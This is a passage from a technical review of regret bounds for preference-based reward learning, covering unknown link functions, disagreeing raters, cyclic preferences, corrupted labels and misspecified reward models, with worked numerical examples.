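| increasing | STOR: explore, then commit | d^(2/3) T^(2/3) | 1 million |
| increasing | ESTOR | dK^(3/2) √T | 8.9 million |
| increasing, normal features | ESTOR | d√(T log K) | 170,000 |
| general, normal features | GSTOR, Kang and colleagues | d^(3/8) T^(3/4) | 2.4 million |
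| general | ZoomSIB-UCB, Dey and colleagues | d² T^(2/3) | 22 million |

For increasing curves, the regret bound therefore keeps its √T rate even when the link is unknown. In simulations, ESTOR's regret was comparable to that of the best algorithms that knew the curve, and ESTOR ran hundreds of times faster than one of them. For general curves, the newer bound improves the rate from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) but grows much faster with the number of features, d. With ten features, it is smaller than the older bound only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds.

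The simulations of Dey and colleagues are more encouraging. After 40,000 rounds, GSTOR had up to ten times the regret of their method. However, their method stopped exploring once its estimate had settled, whereas the exploration phase in the theorem would have lasted about 117,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is longer than the whole run. ESTOR's regret became linear when the curve was not increasing, so choosing between the methods requires some knowledge of the curve's shape.

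### Raters who disagree

A reward model fitted to pooled labels treats all raters as one person. Suppose 40% of raters have a score gap of +5 in favour of the first of two answers, and 60% have a gap of −2. The mean gap is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = +0.8. But the first answer wins only

0.4σ(5) + 0.6σ(−2) = 0.47

of the comparisons, so the fitted gap is log(0.469/0.531) = −0.12. More labels would only measure this negative gap more precisely, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward would give the second answer.

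Saturation causes the reversal. A gap of 5 already produces a preference 99.3% of the time, so raising it to 50 would add only 0.3 percentage points to the first answer's win rate. Which answer should win is debatable, because the labels follow the majority while the mean gap gives more weight to strong feelings. A large gap may also reflect consistent labelling rather than strong feelings.

The pooled labels may not follow any Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Suppose half of the raters give three answers scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half are indifferent. The first answer then beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. Under a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the odds multiply, so the first would beat the third 83% of the time. It actually does so 74% of the time, so no three scores can reproduce all three rates.

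If the data record who gave each label, developers can fit personalised rewards, at the price of needing labels from every person. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, instead keep a single ideal reward and ask how much deviation from it a learner can tolerate. In each of T episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all the episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference. For linear rewards and known transitions, it is of order

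d√(T/M) + dω.

The first term shrinks as M grows, because averaging M independent labels divides the variance of the noise by M, but the second term does not, because all the sources may be wrong in the same direction. The algorithm gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, as the dueling-bandit algorithm RCDB does, so that ω does not multiply √T. A learner that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. For d = 10, a million episodes, 25 sources and ω = 200, the bound is about 4,000, while ω√T is 200,000.

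Some dependence on ω is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T, the other beats it with probability 1/2, and every source answers at random. The total deviation is at most ω, but the labels don't depend on which action is better, so any learner has an expected loss of about ω/2 in at least one of the two possible cases. If the learner must also learn the transitions, the bound has an extra term of order √(H²d_P³T), where d_P is the number of transition features. More sources do not reduce this term, because they all judge the same trajectory.

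The limit on ω excludes most lasting differences in taste. If the ideal gap is +0.8, the first answer should win 69% of comparisons, but a rater with a gap of −2 prefers it only 12% of the time. That rater adds 0.57 to the total deviation ω each time this pair appears. When ω grows in proportion to T, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Shi and colleagues leave the case of raters with different legitimate goals to future work.

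### Preferences that run in a circle

Disagreement can also produce a cycle, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups score three answers as follows.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose two of three equal-sized groups prefer answer A to B by a reward gap of 2, and the third prefers B to A by 4. Then A beats B with probability (2σ(2) + σ(−4))/3 ≈ 0.59. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A 59% of the time. No single reward function can reproduce these preferences with an increasing link that maps a gap of 0 to 1/2, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If each pair is equally common in the data, the best Bradley-Terry-Luce fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

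The generalised bilinear preference model, which Lee and colleagues use in their 2026 analysis of penalised learning, replaces the difference of two scores with a product of the two feature vectors:

P(a ≻ b | x) = μ( φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b) ).

Θ is an unknown d × d skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two answers therefore reverses the sign of the product, so the two preference probabilities add up to 1. The rank of Θ is at most 2r, and a low rank means that a few patterns explain all the preferences.

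The example needs only two features, with the three answers at equal angles around a circle of radius 1. Θ has s and −s off the diagonal and zeros on it, so the product for two answers is s times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. With s = 0.44 and the logistic link, each answer beats the next one round the circle 59% of the time. The model also includes ordinary linear rewards, because if one feature is always 1, a matrix of rank 2 reproduces ⟨θ, φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)⟩. The extra flexibility raises the number of unknowns from d to d(d − 1)/2, which is 45 for d = 10 and about 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

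Since every answer loses to some other answer, there may be no best one. Lee and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gives A loses to C 59% of the time, so its win rate falls 0.09 short of one half. Lee and colleagues define regret as the sum of these shortfalls for one of the learner's two policies, measured against its strongest opponent. They subtract a penalty of weight τ from each player's payoff before measuring the shortfalls.

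Their greedy algorithm fits Θ by maximum likelihood, plays the equilibrium for the estimate, and draws the opposing answer from an exploration policy. It assumes that this policy covers every feature direction, with the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ at least C_min. With κ as the worst-case curvature constant, the regret is at most of order

min( κd⁴(log T)²/(τC_min), d²√(κT/C_min) log T ).

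The penalty makes the first rate possible, as it does for scalar rewards. C_min cannot exceed 1/d. With d = 10, C_min = 0.1, κ = 5 and τ = 1, the two expressions are 500,000 and 710,000 for a million rounds, even without their logarithms. Losing every comparison would give a regret of 500,000 before any penalty, so the bounds are informative only over much longer runs.

Another algorithm explores first, then commits to one policy. It uses the low rank and has regret of order κ√(rT/τ)/C_min². This bound has no explicit power of d, but 1/C_min² is at least d². Both algorithms also assume that the learner can compute the equilibrium exactly, which is harder than picking the answer with the highest score.

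### Corrupted labels

Labels can also be false, for example because someone manipulates click counts. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) allows an adversary to see each action and its true label and then change the label, as long as the changes add up to at most C over all rounds. For clicks, C is the number of labels the adversary can flip. If C is at least 1, the regret for clicks is of order

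d√(T/κ*) + κd² + d(1 + κ)C.

The first two terms are the standard ones for uncorrupted labels, so corruption adds to the regret without multiplying √T. With d = 10, κ = κ* = 5, a million rounds and 100 flipped clicks, the leading term is about 4,500 and the corruption term is 6,000. Raising κ and κ* to 150 reduces the leading term to 820 but increases the corruption term to 151,000.

The algorithm combines one-pass estimation with a weight for each label. For clicks, a label on an action with features φ gets weight

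min( 1, α/‖φ‖_(H⁻¹) ), with α of order √d/C,

where H is the information gathered so far. One false label does the most harm in a direction with little other data, so labels in such directions count for less. For d = 10 and C = 100, α is about 0.03, and a label for an action of width 0.3 counts as a tenth of a label. The algorithm cannot tell which labels are false, so it discounts honest ones too. It must also know C, or an upper limit on it.

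A regret term of order dC is unavoidable. Suppose one of d actions is better than the rest by Δ, and the adversary lowers that action's rewards to match the others. The adversary uses about Δ of its corruption budget C each time the learner plays the best action, and nothing otherwise. A learner that cannot tell the actions apart plays the best one about once in d rounds, so the budget lasts for about dC/Δ rounds. The learner loses Δ in nearly all of these rounds, for a total loss of about dC.

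The paper also shows that this algorithm can actually incur the factor κ. Suppose one action gets a click half the time and another only about once in κ rounds. The adversary can erase the rare clicks so that the second action gets none for about κC rounds. Those labels come from the flat part of the link, so they add little information, and the optimistic learner keeps playing the poor action. Whether another algorithm could reduce the corruption term to dC is an open question.

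### Whether a wrong model can still rank well

Inaccurate reward estimates do no harm if the best action still has the highest estimate. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example in which two actions have rewards 20 and 18 and a single feature, equal to 3 for the first action and 1 for the second. Every linear model misses at least one of these rewards by 8.5 or more, although the rewards differ by only 2. But without noise, any least-squares fit gives a weight between 20/3 and 18, depending on how often the learner has tried each action. The weight is therefore positive, so the first action always has the higher estimate.

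Banerjee and Gopalan generalise this to any number of actions. The linear model can be fitted exactly to the true rewards of any d actions with linearly independent features. If every such fit ranks the best action first, so does every least-squares fit to noiseless data, because a least-squares fit is a weighted average of the exact fits. When this condition holds, they prove regret of order √T for unmodified LinUCB, and for a greedy learner that explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t. The size of the misfit does not affect the rate in T. The result is consistent with the ε√d barrier, which describes the worst case over all problems with a given misfit.

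However, the condition is hard to meet. If the two actions were worth 3 and 20, the fitted weight would still be positive, and a greedy learner would lose 17 in every round. The features are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing something about the rewards. With 20 actions and ten features, the condition requires up to 184,756 exact fits to give the same best action.

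Liu, Shi and Sun warn against relying on a wrong model because optimisation exploits its errors. Lattimore and colleagues point to a theoretical counterpart. If actions come from the same distribution as the data, the average squared error of a linear fit is of order d/n + ε², so the misfit is not multiplied by d. For the worst action, the misfit is multiplied by √d, and a learner that maximises the estimate may choose that action.

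A reward model can therefore pass an accuracy test and still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose 99% of answers have rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, and the model predicts these rewards exactly. The other 1% have a flaw that makes their true reward 0, but the model scores them 10. The model still ranks 99% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what best-of-N sampling then returns.

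| N | Chance of a flawed answer | Expected true reward | With a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | below 0.001 | 3.24 |

The defence is therefore strongest when there are few actions and the learner can try them all, and weakest when a policy searches a vast set of answers that nobody has labelled. Pessimism guards against errors from a lack of data, but if no choice of weights can express the flaw, the confidence ellipsoid shrinks around a wrong estimate as labels accumulate. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits the search, but it also limits the gains. In the example, the penalised optimum gives a flawed answer 99% of the time for τ = 1 and 21% of the time for τ = 3, but its expected reward for τ = 3 is only 0.26.
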